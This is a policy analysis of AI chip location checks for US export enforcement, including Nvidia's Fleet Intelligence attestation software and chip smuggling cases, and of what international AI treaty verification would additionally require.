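Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and of running the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to the 2024 IAPS study, but that study's estimate for setting up and maintaining the whole system for several years is under $1 million. IAPS calculates that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though it calls this calculation "extremely tentative". At those rates, running fifty landmarks would cost at most $325,000 a year. A denser or better-protected network might explain part of the difference.

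Either estimate is small for the industry. If the network served ten million chips, even $12.5 million a year would come to $1.25 per chip. Investigating chips that respond late or not at all may be more expensive, since each case could require calling the customer, checking the network or visiting the site.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared pings with physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the scenarios (interview with Feldgoise in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

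The result makes sense, since a landmark can repeat a check thousands of times for almost nothing, while an inspector must travel to every site. But all 10 million scenarios are simulations, and no location check has yet run on exported chips long enough to show how smugglers respond. If smugglers found a cheap way to defeat the pings, the cost advantage could disappear. Feldgoise himself said that the method has "serious limitations" and that how much it would deter smuggling is unknowable.

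CSET also assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, GPS and requests to mail in a chip all failed on security. Feldgoise recommended that BIS accept any method that meets all four. This standard is stricter than the June text of the Act, because a company's formal statement that it can account for its chips would be unlikely to meet it.

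He sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose running pings continuously, using video checks for periodic confirmation, and sending inspectors to high-risk sites or places where something looks wrong.

### Technical limits

The calculation assumes the signature came from the right chip. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another machine near the landmark, and that machine would answer quickly and correctly while the real chip was running somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting the key as the main security problem for remote location checks, and think the checks will probably need chips that are harder to tamper with. Retired chips need protection too. Maarten Bron, managing director at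 the test-equipment company Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that secrets recovered from a discarded chip could, in theory, let another device take over its identity.

How much protection the key needs depends on who might attack it. IAPS thinks an imperfect check would deter companies that fear being caught, but expects skilled and determined opponents could get around it. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. Treaty verification needs a much higher standard because the opponent may be a state that spends heavily and does not mind being discovered. For that use, IAPS says the software or hardware would have to be provably secure.

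Attackers could also target the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. Someone who took control of one could make it report any times they chose. In one experiment that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's estimated position by about 700 km. Some calculation methods stay accurate when a limited share of the landmarks report false times, and operators can spread the servers across several companies and countries. But in the simple test of nearness, one false report of a fast reply could be enough to clear a chip, unless the rules require confirmation from a second landmark.

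Pings can't reach chips in transit or storage, so a smuggler can divert a crate between the factory and the data centre without triggering an immediate alert. Once the chips are in China, the buyer can keep them from contacting any landmark. A regulator would notice only if a record showed that those chips should have started responding by a certain date, and the June text of the Act leaves such a record optional.

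## Nvidia's location tool, from optional software to condition of sale

Nvidia has already deployed software that can report roughly where its chips are. It announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for running data centres. On 30 November 2026, it said that some foreign customers would have to use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Congress had not yet required any location check.

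### What the customer installs

Fleet Intelligence combines an online service hosted by Nvidia with a small program, called the agent, that runs on the customer's servers. To enrol a server, the customer's administrator obtains an access token from Nvidia, installs the agent and enters a command. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes. Nvidia says in its May 2026 launch article that the service is free and that the agent can read a server's settings but not change them. The agent's source code is public, so customers can check what it sends.

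According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent sends each chip's serial number and unique identifier, the server's name, its private and public internet addresses, and details of its software and disks. It then keeps sending readings such as clock speed, temperature and memory use. Nvidia gives an operational reason for collecting each item. For example, it uses the serial number to handle warranties and returns. Nvidia doesn't mention exports in its reasons for collecting the identifying data.

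Nvidia can learn far more from the agent's readings than from a timed reply, though the agent does not copy the customer's models or training data. Months of figures on memory use and power draw would show how heavily a customer uses its chips, and when. The Chip Security Act would not require companies to collect any of these figures.

### How it identifies a chip

The service runs attestation once a day or on demand. The agent requests measurements of the chip's built-in software, and the chip signs them with its own key. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces for each new version of the software. The customer's dashboard then shows a pass or a fail.

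In Fleet Intelligence, this step works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent also runs on the older Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations (Hopper includes the H100 and H200). For those chips, the service has only the serial number reported by the agent, which runs on a computer the customer controls. A dishonest customer could alter the agent's public code so that an ordinary computer reported the serial numbers of H100s already sent to China. Nvidia may be able to fix this with software, since the prototype location check mentioned earlier worked on an H100.

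An ordinary computer could not forge a Blackwell chip's signature, but it could pass Nvidia's challenge to a real Blackwell chip in China and send back the answer. Attestation alone would not expose this relay, so the system also needs a reliable location check.

### How it estimates a location

The location check is the least documented part of Fleet Intelligence. Customers enter some of the location data themselves. When enrolling a server, the administrator can assign it to a "compute zone", which Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* describes as a region or data centre with a location. The entry is optional, and the customer can overwrite or clear it later. A server without a zone appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. These labels help a company organise its own machines, but they don't prove to an auditor where the machines are. The server's public internet address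 is only slightly better evidence, because it is easy to disguise.

Evidence from signal delay would be harder to fake. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software would approximate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide, citing Reuters, compared the accuracy to that of an estimate based on an internet address. Nvidia told Wccftech that the result indicates the country where the chip is operating. Knowing the country would usually be enough for the June text of the Act.

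However, Nvidia's usage and inventory guides do not describe any timing measurement. Its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention data fields for location but do not explain how the service fills them. Nvidia announced the November requirement without giving a starting date or the exact method of checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the timed reply carries the chip's own signature. If it does not, the delay shows only where the answering computer is.

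### What an auditor would receive

Customers log in to the dashboard to see the results. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia runs the service, so it holds the same data. BIS does not seem to have direct access. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the announcement as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

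An auditor would probably work from the inventory report. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page, it lists when each server enrolled in the service and, if the server was later removed, when that happened. The customer can request a copy with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia says a valid signature proves that the service produced that exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the agent sent true data, so it would not correct a false compute zone entered by the customer.

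Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 100 servers, enrols them all, and later smuggles ten to China. It can stop those ten from reporting with a single command, but the service would still have a record of them, and an auditor could ask where they went. If the company had enrolled only 90 servers, the report would show nothing missing, and the auditor would need separate sales records to discover the other ten.

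### From opposing back doors to requiring location checks

In August 2025, when some policymakers and commentators wanted kill switches in exported chips, Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), arguing that these would give hackers a way in. In its December 2025 post on the new software, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors and added that they have no "hardware tracking technology". By then, China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about possible back doors. Tom's Hardware noted that even if the service showed Nvidia that some of its chips were in China, the company could not switch them off.

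Nvidia has changed its account of what the software is for. The December 2025 post presented it as a way to save energy and find failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. Infobae reported that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would work against smugglers. When MIT Technology Review asked about this in early October 2026, Nvidia avoided the question and said diversion was insignificant. Two months later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

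Foster's account suggests that Nvidia was more confident in private than in public. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the bill's location requirements in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives said that of course they could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

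Three months after Nvidia announced software that could report which country a chip was in, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly claimed that tracking was untested and potentially infeasible. That claim is hard to defend for the basic technique, because Nvidia, a leading member of the association, was already preparing to release software that used it.

### The November requirement

The new rule applies to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. American cloud companies do not have to use the tool, and foreign universities, ordinary businesses and resellers apparently don't either. A shell company that buys servers only to ship them on would not be a neocloud, although it might pretend to be one.

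Foreign operators have their own reasons to take BIS audits seriously. American export controls apply to a chip for as long as it exists. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that even a data centre that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable if restricted chips or banned users turn up there. An inventory report signed by Nvidia could help such an operator show that it had kept track of its chips.

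Nvidia said in the announcement that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If that figure is comparable with the "tens of millions" of GPUs that Nvidia counts in approved countries, the tool covers under 1 percent of them. The figure does not show how many of the chips are outside the United States, or how many are Blackwell chips, which can prove their identity through the service, unlike older ones.

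Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the software requirement or penalize customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to them.

### Megaspeed and the limits of a vendor's inspections

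Nvidia has already stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singaporean customer that the Justice Department is investigating over possible diversion of chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and will cooperate with the American authorities.

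Huang's testimony is hard to reconcile with his October claim that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, unless the blocked inspections came later or concerned other shipments. Either way, Nvidia could inspect only what the customer let it see. It could refuse future sales, but that would not recover chips already delivered.

Separately, Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with reported links to a Megaspeed executive. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nobody has proved who moved them or how. Fleet Intelligence might have helped if the Malaysian customer had enrolled the servers, because their disappearance would have left a record.

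### When the chip's maker also runs the check

Engineers distinguish three roles in attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. In an example from *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the internet standards body IETF, the relying party is a bank that might refuse to exchange data with a computer that fails the check. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia designs the attester, runs the verifier, issues the certificates that authenticate each chip's key, and decides which software measurements count as correct. BIS would be the relying party.

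This arrangement makes practical sense because Nvidia knows best what the software on its chips should look like. Even Intel, which runs its own attestation service, relies on Nvidia's verifier for Nvidia GPUs. But outsiders therefore have little to compare Nvidia's verdict with. The agent's public code shows customers what data leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards. Nvidia also does not publish the signatures on its reports in a public log. It says the signatures are secure without one, but a log would make it harder for anyone at Nvidia to issue two conflicting reports unnoticed.

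Nvidia also has mixed incentives to catch smugglers. Finding one may protect its reputation and its access to export licences, but it also loses a customer. Its liability for resales depends partly on what it knows, and the service would give it more information it might have to act on. Members of Congress already doubt its diligence. After hearing Teter testify, Mast said Nvidia's controls had probably been "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

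If BIS distrusts the results, it can subpoena Nvidia and send its own inspectors, but a foreign government would have much less recourse. It would depend on certificates and verdicts from an American company that has publicly promised to support American export enforcement, and the US government could order that company to change how the service works. A neocloud that wants to keep buying chips may tolerate this, but a state would hardly accept the results as proof that a rival was keeping to a treaty.

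Fleet Intelligence works only with Nvidia hardware. It is unclear whether AMD, Google, or Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have a comparable tool for AI chips in customers' hands. A treaty would have to cover Chinese chips as well, but Nvidia has neither the certificates nor the reference values to verify them.

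## What a treaty needs that an export check does not supply

An export check shows the exporting state whether someone has broken its export rules, whereas treaty verification has to satisfy every party that the others are complying. The same landmark server or inspector could help with either task, but a result that is good enough for BIS may be worthless to a treaty party.

Avellar and Grunewald sort their methods for exported chips into checks on end location (where a chip is), end user (who holds it) and end use (what it is for). The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool mostly concern location, so the table compares a location check on exported chips with verification of a treaty that limits how states develop and use AI.

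| Requirement | Location check for export control | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this chip in a forbidden country? | Where are all the chips that matter, and what are they doing? |
| Opponent | A smuggler or dishonest customer | A state with its own engineers and intelligence services |
| Who must believe the result | The exporting government, and a court if it prosecutes | Every party to the treaty |
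| Chips covered | Exported chips above a performance threshold | All chips that could be used to break the rule, whoever made them |
| Tolerable error | Large, if the check still catches or deters some smugglers | Small enough that no serious violation fits inside it |
| Secrecy of the method | The agency can hide its schedule, thresholds and sources | All parties must be able to examine the equipment and procedures |
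| After a violation | Refused licences, fines, prosecution | Questions, further inspections, then sanctions or withdrawal |

### Where a chip is and what it is doing

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. One party has a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is plausible because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

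100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The data centre's operator could therefore break the treaty in a month without moving a chip. Every timed reply that month would correctly show that the chips were where they should be. The replies would be the same if the chips had spent the month on inference, which means answering customers' questions with an existing model.

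A power meter would reveal more than a ping, since training and inference draw power differently. But Baker and colleagues consider such readings too coarse to verify a ban on particular kinds of training or deployment, and a cheating state could try to make training look like inference or the reverse.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four tasks: checking whether reports of work are true, checking whether the reported work obeys the rules, finding unreported work in known data centres, and finding unreported work on hidden chips. A location check helps only with the search for hidden chips.

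A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks the inspectors do worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this task exposes the cheating. Perfect location checks would add almost nothing if the state could train a banned model undetected in a known data centre.

### Treaty rules that location could support

A ban on transfers is the closest treaty equivalent of an export rule. If the parties agreed not to supply AI chips to certain countries, they could use timed replies to show that registered chips had not gone there. The check would work much as it would under the Chip Security Act if all parties trusted the keys and the landmarks.

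The parties might also promise to keep their chips at declared sites. A timed reply is too imprecise to confirm that the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that is available now, in which international inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave.

Frequent pings could supplement the cameras. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes sending a chip challenges every few seconds, which would leave its owner little time to disconnect the chip and tamper with it.

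Verifying a limit on the number of chips is harder. If inspectors receive replies signed with 50,000 different keys, there are probably at least 50,000 chips, but they learn nothing about unregistered chips. To put an upper bound on the total, they would need to know how many chips the factories made and what happened to them. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting owners of small quantities. Harack and colleagues add that the more of a known supply inspectors can account for, the fewer chips anyone can be hiding, though a secret factory would make that calculation wrong.

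A very low limit on chips could also enforce a limit on training. At the speed used above, 5,000 chips could do about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A state that provably had no more than 5,000 chips could not reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, whatever it used them for. But this limit would also cut off most ordinary uses of AI, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting it.

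### Treaty rules that it could not support

Other rules depend on what happens inside the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop states from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The data centre in the example would reach the monitored range in about four minutes and the ban in about seven hours. The thresholds are strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

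The draft begins with location, because the parties can't monitor chips they haven't found. It then requires them to track new chips and monitor how everyone's chips are used, starting with whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a similar division, under which declared chips could run existing models but not take part in large-scale training. It also discusses limits on training with AI-generated data, which inspectors might check for with software that detects AI-written text.

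Rules on deployment raise the same problem. If a treaty required safety tests before a model's wide release, the parties would need to know that customers were using the model that was tested. A developer could test a cautious version and deploy a different one on the same chips without changing the chips' location or identity.

### Why some errors are tolerable and others are not

A location check can help export enforcement even if it misses most smugglers. If it catches one diverted shipment in three, the smugglers lose a third of their stock, charge more for the two thirds that get through, and risk prison. The government also learns about their routes. It can judge whether these benefits are worth the cost of the check without knowing exactly how many chips got through.

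A treaty party needs to know how bad the violation it missed could be. It is giving up something valuable, perhaps the chance to build a more powerful model, on the understanding that its rival is doing the same. If the rival can secretly build that model with the chips that escaped inspection, the party has given up its own for nothing. The size of the largest hidden training run is roughly:

unaccounted chips × operations per second × time before discovery

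If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 10,000 could do about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to break the limit in the example. If the inspectors could be sure of finding those chips within six months, a hidden run would stay below the limit. Under the stricter limit of 10²⁴, about 80 unaccounted chips could complete a banned run in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99 percent of the million. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case probably contain several hundred chips.

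These calculations depend on the hidden chips being able to work on the same training run from different places. That is harder than using one large data centre, but Harack and colleagues assume it will become possible with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart likewise think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, and mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could train a large model together.

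Progress in AI methods makes the problem worse, because developers can achieve the same results with fewer operations each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that a treaty could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

Juniewicz's estimate of smuggling shows how different the two standards are. Her range is wide, but it is precise enough to show that smuggling is a serious problem for American export controls. A treaty party would find the estimate alarming, because even the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten days if somebody could use them all in one training run.

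States have accepted imperfect verification before. In 1988 George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, defended a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by saying there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that hidden violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues cite both cases and conclude that states will have to decide how much certainty they need. In their example, a flawless system covers only 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, and whether the remaining 20 percent is acceptable depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the state had a million chips, the uncovered 200,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, which would be hard to accept in a treaty meant to prevent a run of that size.

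### An opponent with its own engineers

Unlike a smuggler, a state does not need to make money from cheating. It also controls the data centre and its electricity, network and staff, so its engineers can work on the chips undisturbed for months.

Secure hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect confidential work and verify that a machine's software is genuine. These cases make it risky to assume that a state couldn't extract the key from a particular Nvidia chip, though they don't show that it could.

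A treaty also has to address both sides' suspicions. In an export check, BIS worries that a customer will falsify the evidence, but it can leave the customer to worry about American spying. Under a treaty, the inspected state must be confident that the equipment can't steal its models or sabotage its chips, and the inspecting state must be confident that its rival hasn't tampered with the equipment.

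Neither China nor the United States can examine a finished AI chip and establish that it has no back door. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to map a chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. China could take apart fifty Nvidia chips, find nothing suspicious, and still not know whether the next one contained a back door. The United States would have the same difficulty with Huawei's chips.

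Publishing the design would help but might not be enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals justify each design choice to one another or develop a new design together.

### What can remain secret

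BIS can use surprise because it doesn't have to tell customers when inspectors will come, what delay will make it suspicious, or which informant tipped it off. Treaty inspectors could also choose sites or samples at random, but the parties would need to know in advance what the equipment can do and what information it sends out. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use simple, open-source devices of the same design, which the inspected state could scan and, in some cases, take apart.

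The location of a chip may be a secret. If armed forces come to depend on AI chips, they will not want a rival to know where all of them are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the problem has been manageable before. A timed reply can also be imprecise enough to reveal only the chip's general region.

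Harack and colleagues go further and propose data centres in containers that parties could inspect and monitor closely, then move to undisclosed places. A treaty could need almost the opposite of a location check, because inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not exactly where they were.

### What happens after a violation

BIS can refuse the next licence on suspicion, and it can give evidence to prosecutors who bring charges much later. In the Super Micro case, they brought charges about a year after the alleged shipments. Such a delay is tolerable when the aim is to punish and deter.

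A treaty party may have only weeks to respond to a banned training run. If the run takes 29 days, inspectors who visit every three months could find the evidence after the model is finished, when its owner may already have copied it elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and how often they must visit depends partly on how long a state would need to build a weapon.

The parties also have no court that could reliably punish a great power. Baker and colleagues list possible responses by the other parties, including sanctions, ending their own compliance, and even cyber or military attacks. A false alarm could therefore do far more damage than a mistaken export case. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre. Refusing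 to cooperate might itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear inspections. The treaty would have to define refusal carefully, because chips often stop responding for innocent reasons.

### How far recent studies rely on the chip

Researchers disagree on how much of this work the chips should do. The most informative method would have each chip keep a signed record of its jobs, showing which code and data produced a model. Two existing features could support this method. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved built-in software, and confidential computing shields a program and its data from outsiders, including the machine's owner. An inspector could then test a developer's model without copying the model or revealing the test.

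Baker and colleagues expect current versions of these features to have serious security flaws. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, not counting the lost computing time.

Harack and colleagues are willing to use the confidential computing already in Nvidia's recent chips, but they would add inspections and continuous monitoring. Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The researchers are more doubtful about building new verification features into AI chips, because manufacturers would need years to produce enough of these chips and rivals would struggle to check that the features did nothing besides verification.

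Aarne and Petrie rely more on new hardware. They want a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. The processor could verify claims about the chip's past work or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. To trust it, rivals would need an accepted design, oversight of the factories, and a register of chip plants, relevant chips and data centres. If two hostile groups of countries could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different answers.

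Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching someone who had compromised 1,000 of them. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent if only 80 are compromised. Random testing at that rate might deter a large fraud but would only weakly protect the 10²⁴ limit, because 80 chips could be enough to break it.

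### Separate equipment

Monitoring devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because engineers can build them from older, simpler components that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think such devices could be ready in as little as several months of focused work, though a complete system would take a few years. In one of their schemes, network equipment records a short code for every piece of data that passes. The code does not reveal the data, but the owner can later use it to prove that the data produced for inspection is the same. The inspection would happen in a neutral data centre that both sides built and guarded.

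Baker and colleagues propose devices that copy samples of the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. A secure computer could then repeat random parts of a reported training run to check whether it gets nearly the same result. The sensors would show whether the chips had done much more work than their owner reported. These methods can be fitted to existing chips, but they could miss smaller violations because their measurements have margins of error. Reading all the traffic between chips, rather than just samples, would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

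*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the equipment farther from the chips, to the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would produce raw evidence of how the chips were used, without requiring rivals to trust the same processor. Somebody would still have to check that the evidence matched the owner's report and that the reported work obeyed the rules.

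Scher and Thiergart prefer to make some violations impractical. They suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the rest of the world. The slow connections would be fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables and buildings, but not to the owner's code.

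### Inspectors and informants

Inspections are the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a top level of AI auditing that would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised that level considered it not yet feasible.

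Baker and colleagues also count on informants, because a large training project involves many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about a project, although people must still build and maintain the data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely heavily on intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips, with help from company records, electricity data and inspections of suspicious sites.

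Most of these methods need a known owner to cooperate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explicitly assumes this for declared chips. Export enforcement often deals with a shell company that has already disappeared, so practice at finding smugglers would not by itself teach inspectors how to examine a cooperative data centre whose government may be cheating.

A method can also work technically and still be politically impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify that computing power above an agreed threshold is not being used for a violation. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, as well as legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Its judgements of feasibility therefore don't show whether China would accept a given method, or whether the United States would allow Chinese inspectors into its own data centres.

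### Useful without international trust

An enforcement mechanism can be useful without meeting all these requirements. The United States can use a location check to decide whom to license or investigate, even if the Chinese government does not believe the result. Aarne and Petrie expect that the first guarantee processors may be improvised for particular chips, without any attempt to make them fully trustworthy to other states. They think such a system would become unacceptable for international use in the long run, as concern about possible attacks grew.

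Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which the United States might not need a treaty, at least for a time. If export controls kept its rivals far behind and strong security stopped them from stealing its models, it could control the most advanced AI through domestic law. That would require a large lead, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. Better enforcement of export controls could widen the gap, but the improvement would have to be large.

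Enforcing export controls could also make a treaty easier to verify, because if fewer chips disappear into the grey market, inspectors have fewer to look for later. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating AI chips in a few countries would reduce the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty needed. These benefits would not depend on China accepting an American chip's signature, and are separate from the experience that engineers and inspectors might gain.

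The United States could use its own location data to check another state's declarations, as it would satellite images or reports from spies. If China declared 100,000 American chips and BIS had evidence of 300,000, American negotiators would know what to ask about. But they might not be able to share the evidence without revealing how they got it, and China could dismiss it as fabricated. China would also need its own evidence about American data centres, which the Chip Security Act would not provide because it exempts chips inside the United States.

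## The case that enforcement builds a base for treaties

Avellar and Grunewald argue only briefly that export control can serve as a testbed for treaties. The argument depends on four premises. Export checks and treaty checks have to share components. Work against real smugglers has to teach things that laboratory trials would miss. Enforcement has to bring money and deadlines that treaty research lacks. Governments have to be able to share what they learn, even with states they distrust, because lessons kept inside one government can't help two rivals check on each other.

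### What carries over

Much of the equipment and paperwork could serve both purposes, although a treaty would need to change parts of it.

| Component | What a treaty could reuse | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The signed challenge and the software that checks it | Who issues the certificates, and how well the chip protects its key |
| Chip registry | The records, and practice in keeping them current | Which chips it covers, and who can read it |
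| Landmark servers | Timing software and years of data on normal delays | Who runs the servers, and where they stand |
| Audit procedures | Random sampling, document checks and tests of equipment | Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing |
| Accredited auditors | Trained people and a written standard for their work | The body that accredits them |

The registry may be the most valuable of these. Inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are in a building unless somebody has recorded which chips should be there, and BIS has few such records. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many it has now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though "Data Center Validated End Users", operators that BIS has approved in advance, must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar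 and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to others, and they propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

Aarne and Petrie, who start from what a treaty would need, also want a registry of relevant chips. Rehman argues that the record in the Chip Security Act should be compulsory, partly because it could be "super useful" for verifying a treaty. This argument is stronger because a registry is hard to start late. Software can be added when negotiators ask for it, but if a registry begins on the day a treaty is signed, its operators have to reconstruct where millions of older chips went from the records of resellers that may no longer exist.

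This field has no accredited auditors yet. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would approve independent firms to do work it lacks the staff to do. The auditors could trace a random sample of chips through the paperwork from factory to data centre, visit sites, direct video tours, and check whether exporters had properly vetted their customers. After each visit they would file a standard report listing the serial numbers they had checked, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations.

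Such a scheme would need rules about who chooses the auditor, because a customer that can pick its own will be tempted to pick a lenient one. BIS could assign auditors at random and repeat some of their inspections with its own staff. BIS approval alone would give China no reason to accept an auditor, but a treaty body could adopt the written standard and hire people who had worked under it.

The largest gap is in checking what chips are doing. The closest method on Avellar and Grunewald's list is an audit of how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, the audit could clear customers who had rented too little computing to reach the limit, but it would not show what the other customers had done with their computing. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as new and moderately effective. It would be useful for export enforcement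 if the rules covered cloud access, an area Commerce entered only in November 2026.

### The Super Micro case

The indictment of three men associated with Super Micro describes in unusual detail how smugglers may deceive inspectors. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers in its own name, with false documents presenting it as the end user. The servers allegedly passed through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

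Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

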